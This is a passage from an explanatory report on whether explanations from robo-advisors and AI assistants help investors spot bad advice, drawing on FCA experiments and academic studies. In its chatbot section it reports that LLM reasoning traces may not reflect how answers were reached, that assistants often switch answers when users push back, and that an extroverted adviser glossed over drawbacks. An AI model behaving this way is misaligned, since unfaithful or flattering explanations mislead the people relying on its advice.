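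Customers' Sharpe ratios, which divide a portfolio's return above that of a safe investment by its volatility, rose by 16.1%, mainly because their portfolios became less risky. Expected returns fell slightly. Rossi and Utkus call their results descriptive because customers chose whether to join. But the robo-advisor made the trades, so it very probably caused the changes in what people held. Utkus worked at Vanguard until 2020, and Rossi is an unpaid consultant to the company. The customers were fairly wealthy, with a median portfolio of about $408,000, and a human adviser explained the plan to them before they joined.

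A better diversified portfolio can still be unsuitable. Anna would gain little from owning shares in more countries if she still had too much of her money in shares for someone about to buy a flat.

The benefits also vary between investors. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2019) found that people with poorly diversified portfolios had less volatility and better returns after adopting a robo-advisor. *Robo Advisors and Access to Wealth Management* (Reher and Sokolinski, 2024) studied a US robo-advisor that lowered its minimum investment. More middle-class investors joined, and they gained moderately, but poorer people did not join.

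### What people lose by refusing good advice

*Algorithm Aversion as an Obstacle in the Establishment of Robo Advisors* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which 160 German students were given four investment tasks. For each task, they could choose a portfolio themselves or delegate the choice to a robo-advisor. They knew that the robo-advisor would always pick the portfolio with the highest expected payment, but they delegated only 40% of their decisions. When they chose for themselves, they found the best portfolio 36% of the time. Students who never delegated had an expected payment of €6.36, compared with €8.13 for those who always did.

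Filiz and colleagues attribute this to algorithm aversion. But some students may have wanted to solve the puzzles themselves, since doing so cost them less than €2 on average. The experiment also had no human adviser, so it can't show whether they would have been more willing to delegate to a person. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that people generally preferred an algorithm's advice to another person's, but that this preference weakened when the alternative was their own estimate. People may be reluctant to give up their own judgement, whether the adviser is a person or an algorithm.

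Luck can also lead people to reject good advice. Gaudeul and Giannetti (2023), in *Trade-offs in the design of financial algorithms*, had 409 people trade on an artificial stock market for one week alone and one week with an algorithm, then choose between the two for a third week. Only 36.7% chose the algorithm. Even the best algorithm made the right decision only 54.8% of the time, compared with 50% for never trading, so participants often saw good decisions lose money. Success in this market depended largely on chance, yet only 31% of the quarter of participants whose own trades had been most successful adopted the algorithm, compared with 46% of the least successful quarter.

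### What makes people accept more advice

An explanation might stop people from abandoning good advice after one bad result. *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* tested this with a game in which participants ran a lemonade stand for two weeks. Each day they saw a weather forecast and the price of lemons, and decided how many cups to make. From the third day, they could switch to an adviser's number after choosing their own. The explanations were a few words long. One described the recommendation as based on several years of lemonade stand data, another added the participant's previous sales and market demand, and a third gave the algorithm's certainty as 90%.

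On the first day of advice, 73% of people who saw the certainty figure followed the recommendation, compared with an average of 57% for the other explanations. Over the next few days, the advice matched demand exactly and the type of explanation mattered less. Then, on a day with a sunny forecast, the adviser recommended the maximum of ten cups and nobody bought any. Far fewer people followed the advice the next day, but the drop was smaller among those who had seen the certainty figure or the longer list of data than among those without an explanation. People with explanations offered to pay an average of 1.77 coins, compared with 1.01 for those without, a small difference given that each coin was worth two US cents.

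Ten cups was a sensible recommendation for a sunny day, so people who kept following the advice were right not to overreact. But the explanations gave them no way to know that the recommendation was sensible. The same short explanations would probably also have kept people following a faulty algorithm.

The format of a performance figure may also matter. *Algorithmic versus Human Advice* (You, Yang and Li, 2022) compared the influence of identical advice from algorithms and humans, and reports that the difference depends on whether and how people see the adviser's record. An accurate figure can help clients decide how much to rely on a service in general, but if a robo-advisor told Anna that 90% of its recommendations were suitable, she still wouldn't know whether hers was.

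In *Formal verification for roboadvisors* (2025), Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues found that neither a certificate nor formal verification, a mathematical proof that software has a particular property, increased trust in a robo-advisor or significantly changed how much people let it invest. They asked 520 people to imagine inheriting €100,000 and deciding how much to let an adviser invest. Some saw a robo-advisor with no certificate, some saw one certified by the German testing organisation TÜV, and some saw one that had been formally verified. The average investments were €51,673, €54,454 and €56,020, differences that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.538). The median was higher for the verified robo-advisor (€65,000, compared with €50,000 for the others), but a second test that compared ranks also found no significant difference.

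Formal verification could still help clients by preventing bad advice. Tausch and colleagues give the example of proving that cautious clients always receive low-risk portfolios and that only clients who say they are comfortable with risk receive riskier ones. Anna's portfolio would pass this test because she said she stays calm when markets fall. If the firm instead tried to prove that nobody who needs the money within two years receives a portfolio heavy in shares, the software would find a counterexample like hers, and the firm could correct the scoring.

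Involving a human adviser had a larger effect. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment in which 130 customers of a German savings bank decided whether to invest €100 in each of ten personal loans. Customers made each decision alone, then again after advice from an AI, from a banker working with the AI, or from what they believed was a banker alone. Their final decisions matched the advice 15.5 percentage points more often when it came from the banker and the AI together than from the AI alone.

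The bankers did not make the advice more accurate, since seven of the ten recommendations were right with or without them. Customers followed the advice about as often when they thought a banker had worked alone as when they thought a banker had worked with an AI, so they don't seem to have valued the combination in particular. A follow-up experiment suggested that a banker's involvement increased emotional trust, not confidence in the quality of the advice. Customers nevertheless earned about 45% more, according to an analysis that used logarithms of their payoffs. This method gives extra weight to avoiding near-total losses, so the increase in average euros may have been different. Yang and colleagues warn that customers could lose out in the same way if the AI were unreliable.

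Giving clients control can also increase uptake. In *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), 292 people chose between predictions from an algorithm and from another participant. They chose the algorithm 7 percentage points more often if they could adjust its recommendations. But they were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were least accurate, and overall accuracy fell.

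Gaudeul and Giannetti also found that people were more likely to adopt a trading algorithm if they could override it. But people overrode 21.9% of the best algorithm's decisions and only 12.0% of the decisions of a much weaker one that never traded. They would have done better to leave the best algorithm alone and override the weaker one. A "Modify" button may therefore make clients more willing to use a robo-advisor without helping them correct its mistakes.

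### When higher acceptance helps clients

Suppose an explanation raises acceptance of good and bad advice by the same amount. Let g be what a client gains by following good advice instead of doing what she would have done otherwise, and l what she loses by following bad advice. If b is the share of recommendations that are bad and r is the rise in acceptance, then:

average change per recommendation = r × [(1 − b) × g − b × l]

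This is positive if (1 − b) × g is greater than b × l, which means that clients gain on average only if:

b < g ÷ (g + l)

If good advice gains a client 1 unit and bad advice loses her 4, the break-even share of bad advice is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%. If 10% of the advice is bad, 100 extra acceptances bring gains of 90 units and losses of 40, a net gain of 50. If 30% is bad, they bring gains of 70 and losses of 120, a net loss of 50. A larger rise in acceptance increases the total gain or loss but doesn't change the break-even share.

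With these values, explanation A in the worked example exactly breaks even. The break-even share falls quickly as bad advice becomes more harmful:

| Loss from bad advice compared with gain from good advice | Break-even share of bad advice |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 2 times as large | 33% |
| 4 times as large | 20% |
| 9 times as large | 10% |
| 19 times as large | 5% |

Both g and l depend on what the client would have done without the advice. If Anna would otherwise have left her €40,000 in a savings account, accepting the score of 8 would cost her €8,400 if shares fell by 30%. But if she would otherwise have put everything into shares on a friend's tip, the same fall would have cost her €12,000, so even the unsuitable portfolio would save her €3,600. The case for raising acceptance is therefore strongest for people who would make the worst choices alone.

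The condition also assumes that acceptance of good and bad advice rises equally. In He and colleagues' loan experiment, the dashboard raised acceptance of correct advice by 15 points and of wrong advice by 28. If an explanation affected investors the same way, and the harm from bad advice was still four times the benefit from good advice, the break-even share of bad advice would be 15 ÷ (15 + 4 × 28), or about 12% of the cases where the client and the robo-advisor disagreed. An explanation like B, which raised acceptance of good advice and lowered acceptance of bad advice, would help clients whatever the share of bad advice.

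### Objections to raising acceptance

A firm may benefit from giving bad advice. If explanations make clients accept expensive funds as readily as cheap ones, the firm has more reason to recommend the expensive ones. Persuasive explanations could then increase the share of bad advice, which would also harm clients who would have accepted the advice without an explanation.

One reply is that robo-advisors may be less biased than human advisers. Bianchi and Brière point out that robo-advisors follow verifiable procedures, which may limit biased advice. Lambrecht and colleagues note that human advisers may recommend unnecessary trades to earn commission. This is a good reason to prefer a robo-advisor that someone has checked. But a client can't inspect the procedures herself, and she can't learn from a persuasive explanation whether a supervisor has inspected them.

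A robo-advisor can also repeat the same error across many clients. A human adviser who forgets to ask about property purchases affects only their own clients, but a scoring rule with the same fault affects everyone who gives similar answers. Robo-advice also makes portfolios more alike. Before joining Vanguard's service, the middle 80% of the investors Rossi and Utkus studied had between 25% and 100% of their money in shares; afterwards, the range was 40% to 85%. Much of this may be an improvement, because fewer people held extreme portfolios. But if a shared rule is wrong, many clients will lose money in the same market fall.

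The reply is that a shared error is easier to find and correct. A supervisor can submit thousands of invented clients to a robo-advisor and look for unsuitable portfolios, which would be impractical with human advisers. Clients' rejections can also alert the firm. If 2,000 people in Anna's position received an 8 and 60% of them rejected it, the firm would see 1,200 rejections. If a persuasive explanation cut the rejection rate to 45%, the firm would still see 900. The warning would be weaker, but a firm that compared rejection rates between groups of clients could still notice it.

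A harder objection to answer is that nobody can apply the break-even condition without knowing how much advice is bad. The robo-advisor in Lambrecht and colleagues' study gave no bad advice, and Rossi and Utkus measured how portfolios changed but not how many were unsuitable. A firm or supervisor could estimate the share of bad advice by asking qualified advisers to review a random sample. If they found 10 unsuitable recommendations among 200, the estimate would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 9%. That would be well below the break-even share if a bad recommendation did four times as much harm as a good one did good. If it did 19 times as much, the result would be inconclusive.

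Even when the average client gains, the people who receive bad advice do not share in the benefit. Suppose an explanation leads 1,000 more clients to accept their recommendations, and 950 of them gain €100 each while 50 lose €400 each. Together the 1,000 clients gain €75,000, but the 50 lose €20,000 between them. A firm can't use the other clients' gains to justify the portfolios it recommended to those 50, because the suitability rules require its advice to fit each client.

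## Whether clients can find the error in explained advice

Some people expect explanations to help clients see what is wrong with advice, while others expect explanations to persuade clients to agree with it. Belton and colleagues tested this for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) in an experiment with 8,860 adults, who judged credit decisions with the help of one of four explanations.

### Three planted errors

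Each participant read five messages from a fictional credit-card provider. Each message gave the provider's decision on an application and explained how an algorithm had helped make it. Participants imagined they were the applicant, treated the applicant's profile as correct, and decided whether to accept or challenge the decision. They knew the algorithm could make mistakes and earned money for each correct answer.

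The researchers randomly assigned each participant one kind of explanation. The data-centric explanation listed six facts about the applicant, while the feature-based explanation listed only those the algorithm had used and showed whether each had helped or hurt the application. A third version combined the two but covered only the facts the algorithm had used, and a fourth added the exact decision rule.

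Two of the five decisions were correct. One was an acceptance, and the other was the rejection of an applicant who had four debt-collection accounts and was using 96% of the available credit. The researchers counted the other three decisions, all rejections, as wrong because their own model of missed payments, built from real credit files, did not support them.

In the first of these, the algorithm had used wrong data. The explanation showed one debt-collection account, while the profile showed none, so participants only had to compare two numbers to find the error.

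In another case, the algorithm relied on a single fact about the applicant who earned £180,000 and was using 11% of the available credit. The feature-based message for this applicant, reproduced in the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), is a table with one row, showing one debt-collection account. The decision rule stated that anyone with more than 0.5 such accounts in the past 24 months would be rejected. A participant who checked the rule against the profile would find that the algorithm had followed it.

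In the last case, the algorithm ignored an income of £280,000. The applicant also had a late payment, had paid off only 2% of the credit and was using 80% of the limit. The feature-based explanation listed these three facts against the applicant and one in favour, but did not mention the income. This case is less clear-cut than the other two because a sensible person might turn down a high earner with that record.

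The table shows the percentage of participants who judged each decision correctly.

| Decision | Data-centric | Feature-based | Combined | Combined, with decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | 96% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Correct rejection | 94% | 95% | 93% | 93% |
| Rejection using wrong data | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Rejection leaning on one fact | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Rejection ignoring a relevant fact | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |

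Almost everyone caught the wrong data, whichever explanation they saw. Faults in the algorithm's logic were harder to catch, and participants did worse when the explanation revealed more of that logic. With the data-centric explanation, they accepted about 95% of correct decisions and 27% of incorrect ones, a gap of 68 percentage points. With the decision rule, they accepted 95% and 39%, and the gap fell to 56 points. Because participants already accepted nearly all the correct decisions with the data-centric explanation, the experiment can't show whether the rule would also have made people more willing to accept good decisions.

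Participants outside the data-centric group were worse at judging whether the algorithm's decisions were right, but they didn't notice. In those groups, 76% to 78% felt confident that they could challenge a wrong decision, compared with 72% of the data-centric group, and 74% to 78% thought they had enough information, compared with 62%. They were, however, better at naming the fact that most influenced the algorithm's decision (83% to 85%, compared with 67%).

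Some people also challenged a wrong decision without knowing why it was wrong. Among those who challenged the decision that ignored the income, 61% of the data-centric group picked the right reason from a list, compared with 44% of the group that saw the decision rule. Overall, about 31% of the data-centric group and 14% of the decision-rule group both challenged the decision and picked the right reason. This could matter in practice because the provider warned applicants that it would reconsider only if they gave a valid reason.

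### Why more explanation led to worse judgement

Belton and colleagues offer two hypotheses. The first is that an error is harder to see among more information, which could explain why the feature-based and combined groups, who had fewer facts to look through, caught the wrong data slightly more often. The second is that people who are shown a rule tend to check whether the algorithm followed it rather than whether it is sound, perhaps because they leave the choice of rule to the algorithm.

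The best evidence for the second hypothesis comes from comparing the two combined explanations, which differed only in whether they included the decision rule. Adding the rule lowered the share of people who caught the error by 2 percentage points when the data were wrong, 12 points when the decision relied on one fact, and 5 points when it ignored a relevant fact.

The data-centric explanation's advantage is harder to interpret. It showed the £280,000 income next to past applicants' average of £43,166, while the other explanations left the income out, although participants could still find it in the profile. According to the FCA annex, it also warned that the algorithm did not always consider everything on the list, which was close to a hint about the last error. The other versions had no such warning. Participants may therefore have done better because of the information this explanation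 gave them, rather than because it left out the algorithm's logic. Even with the warning, about half of them missed the error.

Every group received an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether any of the four was better than none. Belton and colleagues thought people would have too little information to judge a decision if they knew nothing about how the algorithm had reached it. There was also only one decision of each type, so the 51% may reflect that particular applicant as much as that type of error.

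Credit decisions also differ from investment advice. All three errors led to a rejection, which gives the applicant a reason to look for a mistake. Anna's robo-advisor offers her a portfolio and describes her as comfortable with market swings, so she has much less reason to look for one.

### What readers infer from an omission

The explanations that left out the income may have led readers to think the algorithm had found it unimportant. Xuan and colleagues looked for this kind of mistake with explanations of an algorithm that estimated people's risk of disease. Participants marked each statement about an explanation as "true", "false" or "cannot infer".

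For example, one chart showed how important each health measure was to the algorithm, but not whether a higher value raised or lowered the risk. Participants then read the statement that increasing body-mass index and insulin would raise the predicted risk. The right answer was "cannot infer", even though the statement sounds medically plausible.

Participants correctly judged 68% of the statements about what the importance charts showed. The figure was 85% for diagrams of how the result changed as two measures varied, 53% for counterfactuals and 50% for the model's full structure. When the right answer was "cannot infer", participants did best with counterfactuals, but even then only 39% of their answers were right, compared with 33% expected from guessing. People who understood more of what the explanations covered were not significantly better at recognising what the explanations left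 out.

Anna would probably find this harder than the participants did, because nobody would offer her "cannot infer" as an answer. A firm could add a line listing the facts it holds but did not use, such as "Not used: planned purchase of a flat". None of the explanations in the FCA experiment labelled unused facts this way. Even with such a line, a firm can't list a fact it never asked about.

### Unusual cases

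Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, found a similar effect in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model. Some saw how the model worked, including the $350,000 it added for each bathroom, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment.

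Participants who saw how the two-fact model worked were the best at predicting its output. But on ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than people who saw only the eight-fact model's predictions followed that model, even though following it more closely would have improved their estimates.

The researchers then showed participants an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the model's price was far too high. People who could see the model's workings corrected this price less than people who could not (p = 0.003). The result was the same in a second experiment with prices a tenth as high, closer to those in the rest of the United States. When the apartment was less unusual, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups did not clearly differ in how far they moved from the model's price.

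In the third experiment, participants priced every apartment themselves before they learned that there was a model. Seeing how the model worked then made no detectable difference to how well they corrected its mistakes. This may be because they had already looked closely at each apartment. But the researchers had also shortened the training and stopped asking participants to guess the model's predictions, and these changes may have contributed to the result.

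The fourth experiment tested more directly whether people were overlooking the odd apartments. Some participants saw a message in red pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those who didn't get the message, people who saw the workings again made worse corrections. The message improved corrections, and among people who got it, seeing the workings made no detectable difference.

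Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the extra numbers probably distracted people from the apartment itself. That can't fully explain the FCA results. For the decision that relied on one fact, the feature-based explanation had only one row, yet people did worse with it than with a list of six facts. The problem there seems to have been where the explanation directed their attention, rather than how much they had to read.

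Anna is an unusual case too, since few people who receive a score of 8 plan to spend the money within two years. A robo-advisor could detect this combination and show it to her, much as the red message did. The firm would only need to know that her answers were rare among clients with that score, not that the portfolio was wrong.

### Which errors Anna could verify

Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets a person verify the AI's answer, and that most explanations instead describe how the AI reached it. The paper compares the cases where explanations help to mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. The highlighted routes in Vasconcelos and colleagues' mazes were easy to check, but a list of the words that made an AI call a film review positive isn't enough to verify that answer, because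 the rest of the review may be damning.

Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from earlier studies. In five, they judge that the explanation allowed verification, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. In the other 24, either there was no such gain or the AI's recommendations and confidence scores could have produced it without the explanations. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results had been published, and knowing the results could have influenced their judgments. Doing better than both the person and the AI is also a demanding standard, and an explanation could help clients catch many more errors without meeting it.

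Whether Anna could verify her advice depends on the fault and on what the robo-advisor shows her.

| Fault in the advice | What she would need to see | What she could establish |
|---|---|---|
| The robo-advisor used a horizon of 20 years, not 2 | The horizon it used | The figure is wrong |
| The score left out the flat | What the score assumes about large purchases | The assumption does not hold for her |
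| The score gave her calmness too much weight | The weight of each answer | Little, unless she knows what the weights should be |
| The firm chose expensive funds to earn commission | Cheaper funds with the same investments | She could pay less for the same thing |
| Even the most cautious portfolio is too risky | How much that portfolio could lose | The service has nothing suitable for her |

Each of these checks can reveal a fault but can't prove that a portfolio is right. Fok and Weld make a similar point with a maze that has three exits. If an AI recommends the nearest exit and shows only the route to it, a person can confirm that the route works but would need to see the other two routes to confirm that it is the shortest. The French platform's "Modify" panel shows the other portfolios, but a client would also need to know how each would serve her plans.

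Good advice can also come with a flawed reason. If a robo-advisor recommended the cautious portfolio Anna needs but gave her age as the reason, she might reject it after noticing that 30-year-olds often hold shares.

Fok and Weld add that, for a single decision, whether people can use an explanation to verify the answer matters more than whether the explanation reflects the AI's real reasoning. This holds for a maze, because the walls are on the screen whatever the AI was doing. It holds less well for Anna, whose most reliable check works only if the explanation is faithful. If the screen shows a horizon of two years but the algorithm used 20, she will check the figure, find it correct and accept the portfolio.

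### Financial knowledge

Anna needs no financial knowledge to see that 20 years should be 2. But to object that the flat was left out, she has to know that shares can fall sharply over two years and may not recover in time. Without that knowledge, she could read a clear statement that the score ignores large purchases and see nothing wrong with it. Fok and Weld argue more generally that verifying an answer requires enough knowledge of the task to recognise a good one.

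Financial knowledge should therefore help most with faulty logic and least with wrong data. The FCA results fit this, since people had much more trouble with the logic, but they don't test it. Belton and colleagues adjusted their results only for age and sex. Participants aged 18 to 24 were the least accurate, at 77%, perhaps because they had less experience of credit or perhaps for some other reason. The type of explanation made about as much difference to younger people as to older ones.

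The apartment experiments suggest that familiarity with a subject is not enough to catch a model's errors. Lowering the prices to levels most Americans would recognise did not help people correct the model. Most participants presumably knew that a third bathroom adds little to a one-bedroom apartment, but they still had to think of it while looking at the model's price.

### Higher stakes

In the maze experiments, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when more money was at stake, as the cost-benefit account of checking predicts. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *Raising the Stakes*, got a less encouraging result from a task in which checking was hard. Participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was wrong about half of them. Some participants expected a fixed payment. The others expected each mistake to take 80 cents from a $2 bonus on high-stakes reviews and 10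 cents from a $1 bonus on low-stakes ones.

In the first experiment, 85 people did the task without explanations. On high-stakes reviews, those who could lose money switched to correct advice more often than those on fixed pay and resisted wrong advice about equally well. On low-stakes reviews, they resisted wrong advice less well. Another 76 people did the same task with the words that influenced the AI highlighted. With the highlighting, the benefit of high stakes was no longer statistically significant. People who could lose money again resisted wrong advice less well than those on fixed pay, but the difference was significant only for low-stakes reviews.

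These effects were very small, and accuracy was 48% or 49% in every condition, about the same as chance. Haduong and Smith conclude that pressure made people use the AI's advice more appropriately, but it did not make them right more often. This is most likely because participants had no good way to tell a fake review from a genuine one, however much they wanted to be right. By contrast, people can check a route through a maze by looking at it.

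Anna could lose €8,400, far more than any participant had at stake. That should make her willing to spend longer on the decision. But if her explanation contains only true and favourable facts, she may spend that time confirming them.

### Making people decide first or slow down

Some designs try to make people think before they accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a paper on writing with AI, traces these designs to medicine and aviation, where professionals use checklists, take a "diagnostic time-out" or name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one.

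Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and picked a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested both and was wrong for a quarter of the meals. In one design, people made their own choice before seeing the suggestion; in another, they waited 30 seconds for it; and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. Other participants saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately, some with a note of the AI's confidence, and others had no AI.

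The table shows the results for the choice of which ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Explanation at once | Designs that made people think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The designs clearly reduced overreliance, but on meals the AI got wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since the AI was right about three-quarters of the meals, the figures imply that accuracy on those meals fell from about 72% to 67%. The designs seem to have made people reject some good suggestions along with the bad ones. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show whether deciding first works better than waiting.

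Participants found these designs more complex, and those who trusted or liked a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A firm that chose its screens by customer satisfaction might therefore remove the ones that protect clients best. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy demanding mental work. When the AI was wrong, they got both the ingredient and its replacement right 11% of the time with these designs, compared with 2% when they saw the explanation immediately. For people who enjoy such work less, the rate rose from 3% to about 6%, which could easily be chance.

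Later experiments suggest that deciding before seeing the advice is not enough by itself. In He and colleagues' loan experiment, everyone judged the applicant before seeing the AI's answer, yet people who were shown explanations still gave up most of their correct answers when the AI was wrong. The first choice can also be bad. Many clients on the French platform wanted more risk than the robo-advisor recommended, and asking them to commit to a portfolio beforehand might only make them more determined to keep it.

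Fok and Weld describe another approach, in which the AI presents evidence for and against several options instead of recommending one. A robo-advisor could show Anna one reason for and one reason against each of the scores 2, 5 and 8 before making its recommendation. She would find it hard to overlook a reason against the 8 such as "You could lose a fifth of your deposit before you buy the flat". But she would have more to read, and the firm would have to be willing to print the strongest argument against its own recommendation.

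Whether slowing clients down is worthwhile depends on how much of the advice is bad. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 clients receive an unsuitable portfolio and that the changes in the meal experiment carried over to investing. Acceptance of bad advice would fall from 64% to 48%, which would protect 8 of the 50. Acceptance of good advice would fall by 5 points, so about 48 of the other 950 would turn down a portfolio that suited them. The delay would then benefit clients overall only if accepting a bad portfolio did more than about six times as much harm as accepting a good one did good. A firm could improve this trade-off by slowing down only the clients whose answers conflict, such as those with a high score who need the money soon.

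## Whether the findings hold for chatbots and general AI assistants

Most of the experiments so far tested robo-advisors or AI systems that make one kind of prediction, such as whether a borrower will default. Many people now ask a general AI assistant about money instead. Suppose Anna describes her situation to one, including the flat purchase, and it recommends 70% in shares and 30% in bonds. It adds, "Taking your flat purchase into account, this mix lets your savings grow while the bonds provide stability." The assistant mentions the purchase, which the robo-advisor's rationale left out, but the advice is just as bad.

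### How an assistant's reasons differ

A robo-advisor with fixed weights can show its actual calculation, but an assistant generates its explanation as text. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, therefore treat an assistant's explanation as an argument that its answer is right, without assuming that it describes how the model reached that answer.

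Some models write a long "reasoning trace" before they answer, which looks like a record of how they reached the answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, cite research showing that models do not always follow their own traces and that a correct trace is only loosely linked to a correct answer. They add that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary of the trace, which is even further removed from what the model did.

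People don't seem to notice the difference between explanations a model produces while answering and ones written afterwards. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, participants said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 57% of the traces the model had produced while answering and 83% of the arguments a different model had written afterwards.

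This weakens one of Anna's best checks, which is to compare the facts in an explanation with what she knows about herself. When an assistant mentions her flat, she can't tell whether the flat affected its recommendation of 70% in shares. She could test this by asking the same question in a new conversation without mentioning the flat. If the assistant still recommended 70%, the flat probably made little difference. She might have to repeat the test because, as Kim and colleagues note, models often change their answers when users ask again or object. For the same reason, if she asked "Are you sure?" and the assistant switched to 15% in shares, she couldn't tell whether it had corrected its mistake or only reacted to being questioned.

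Assistants also explain themselves without being asked. Kim and colleagues think this is probably because developers train models on people's preferences, and people prefer longer answers. A robo-advisor's designers can decide whether to include explanations, but for an assistant's designers the more realistic choice is what kind of explanation it gives.

### How many people ask assistants about money

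In July 2026, the FCA surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or would consider buying some within a year. According to the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, four in five of the less experienced investors had used AI for help with investing. Among all respondents, 56% trusted AI tools, 47% trusted television and radio, and 29% trusted social media influencers.

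Many misunderstood their legal position. General-purpose chatbots fall outside the regulator's rules, but 44% believed that regulation covers AI-generated financial information, and 32% thought they could get compensation if the advice went wrong. While 38% thought it was fine to make an investment decision based only on AI output, this doesn't mean they would do so. Most also knew that AI can give inaccurate information (73%) and that they should check its sources (86%).

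Use is lower in the population as a whole. The FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, an April 2026 survey of 5,026 people with bank accounts, found that 16% used AI for at least one personal finance task. Among those who had used it when choosing a financial product, 62% to 80% said they had compared its advice with other information, and 14% to 25% said they had followed its suggestion, depending on the product. But 41% of people who used AI for their finances mistakenly thought they would have a formal way to complain if an assistant's investment advice went wrong, compared with 21% of all respondents.

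### Whether users notice worse financial advice

Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, tested whether people can tell a better AI adviser from a worse one. They analysed results from 60 people at a university, each playing a fictional investor described in a short story. The adviser, built on the small language model Llama 3.1 8B, first asked about the investor's preferences. The participant then discussed four shares with it and ranked them by how much they wanted to invest in each. A financial expert had already ranked the shares by how well they suited that investor.

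The researchers compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation. For four shares, this is:

ρ = 1 − (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ 10

A perfect match gives 1, a reversed order gives −1, and random rankings average 0. Swapping the expert's first and second choices would give 1 − 2 ÷ 10, or 0.8.

Each participant tried two advisers. One group compared an adviser that used the investor's preferences with one that didn't. The other group compared two personalised advisers, one instructed to be extroverted and the other to be conscientious.

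| Adviser | Match with the expert (ρ) | Emotional trust (out of 7) | Willingness to use it (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not personalised | 0.11 | 5.10 | 5.31 |
| Personalised | 0.31 | 5.24 | 5.48 |
| Extroverted | 0.12 | 5.15 | 5.46 |
| Conscientious | 0.26 | 5.04 | 4.89 |

Participants ranked the shares better with the personalised adviser, but they didn't report significantly more trust in it or willingness to use it. They were more willing to use the extroverted adviser than the conscientious one (p = 0.005), although they ranked the shares worse with it. The extroverted adviser used more positive language and tended to pass over serious drawbacks. The groups were small, and Takayanagi and colleagues don't report a statistically significant overall difference in ranking for either comparison, so the ratings of trust and willingness to use are better evidence than the rankings.

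The results also depended on how well the adviser had captured the investor's preferences. When it had captured more than half of them, the personalised adviser's average ρ was 0.48, significantly better than without personalisation. When it had not, the average was −0.23, so participants tended to prefer the less suitable shares. Some of this gap may have arisen because participants who described their preferences clearly were also better at ranking shares.

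A human expert who did the same interviews captured 85% of the preferences, compared with 70% for the language model. For the investor who liked undervalued companies and risk, the model captured only 53%, close to chance. Some participants confused technical terms, and the model sometimes invented preferences, especially after unsure or contradictory answers. A questionnaire can be vague too, but clients can usually see which boxes they ticked, whereas they may never see the profile that a model forms from a conversation.

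Takayanagi and colleagues did not vary the explanations, so they can't show whether better explanations would have helped. Ahmed, Almond and colleagues (2025) did not vary them either in the two pilots they ran for the FCA, reported in *Money Talks*. In the first pilot, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote definitions of financial terms. The best ones had a reading age of 9 or 10, compared with 14 to 16 for the human-written originals, and FCA staff rated most of them accurate.

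Clear language did not guarantee better choices in the second pilot. The FCA's *Money talks* (2025) annexes describe an experiment in which 9,305 UK adults chose one of four savings accounts for an invented saver, who could save £200 a month and would not need the money for a year. One group could read a human-written page of questions and answers, a second could also open a chatbot, and a third had only the chatbot. A language model had written the chatbot's text in advance, and participants could choose from three follow-up questions but not type their own.

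With the page alone, 49% of people chose the right account. Adding the chatbot made no significant difference, and replacing the page with the chatbot lowered the figure by 12 percentage points. About a quarter of the chatbot-only group never opened the chatbot and so saw no guidance. But even those who used it did worse than people given the page, although they were probably more interested in the subject than those who never opened it. The chatbot groups were still more likely to say they would use a chatbot for financial decisions in future. The experiment included no bad advice. A live assistant that answers people's own questions might also do better than this chatbot did.

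An assistant's writing style may affect people more than knowing the advice comes from AI. In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) asked 285 US adults to rate advice on invented financial decisions. For each decision, they kept the recommendation, figures and main reasoning the same but wrote the advice in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner or an online community. Some participants saw a correct source label, some saw a wrong one and some saw none.

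Style affected a wider range of people's judgements than the labels did, and participants preferred the planner's style even without a label. An assistant can imitate that style without a planner's training or accountability. Trust was the strongest predictor of whether people said they would feel comfortable following the advice, but the same people gave both ratings, so a good overall impression would tend to raise both. The study measured intentions and included no deliberately bad advice, so it can't show whether the preferred style makes people accept worse recommendations.

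### Reasons, sources and contradictions

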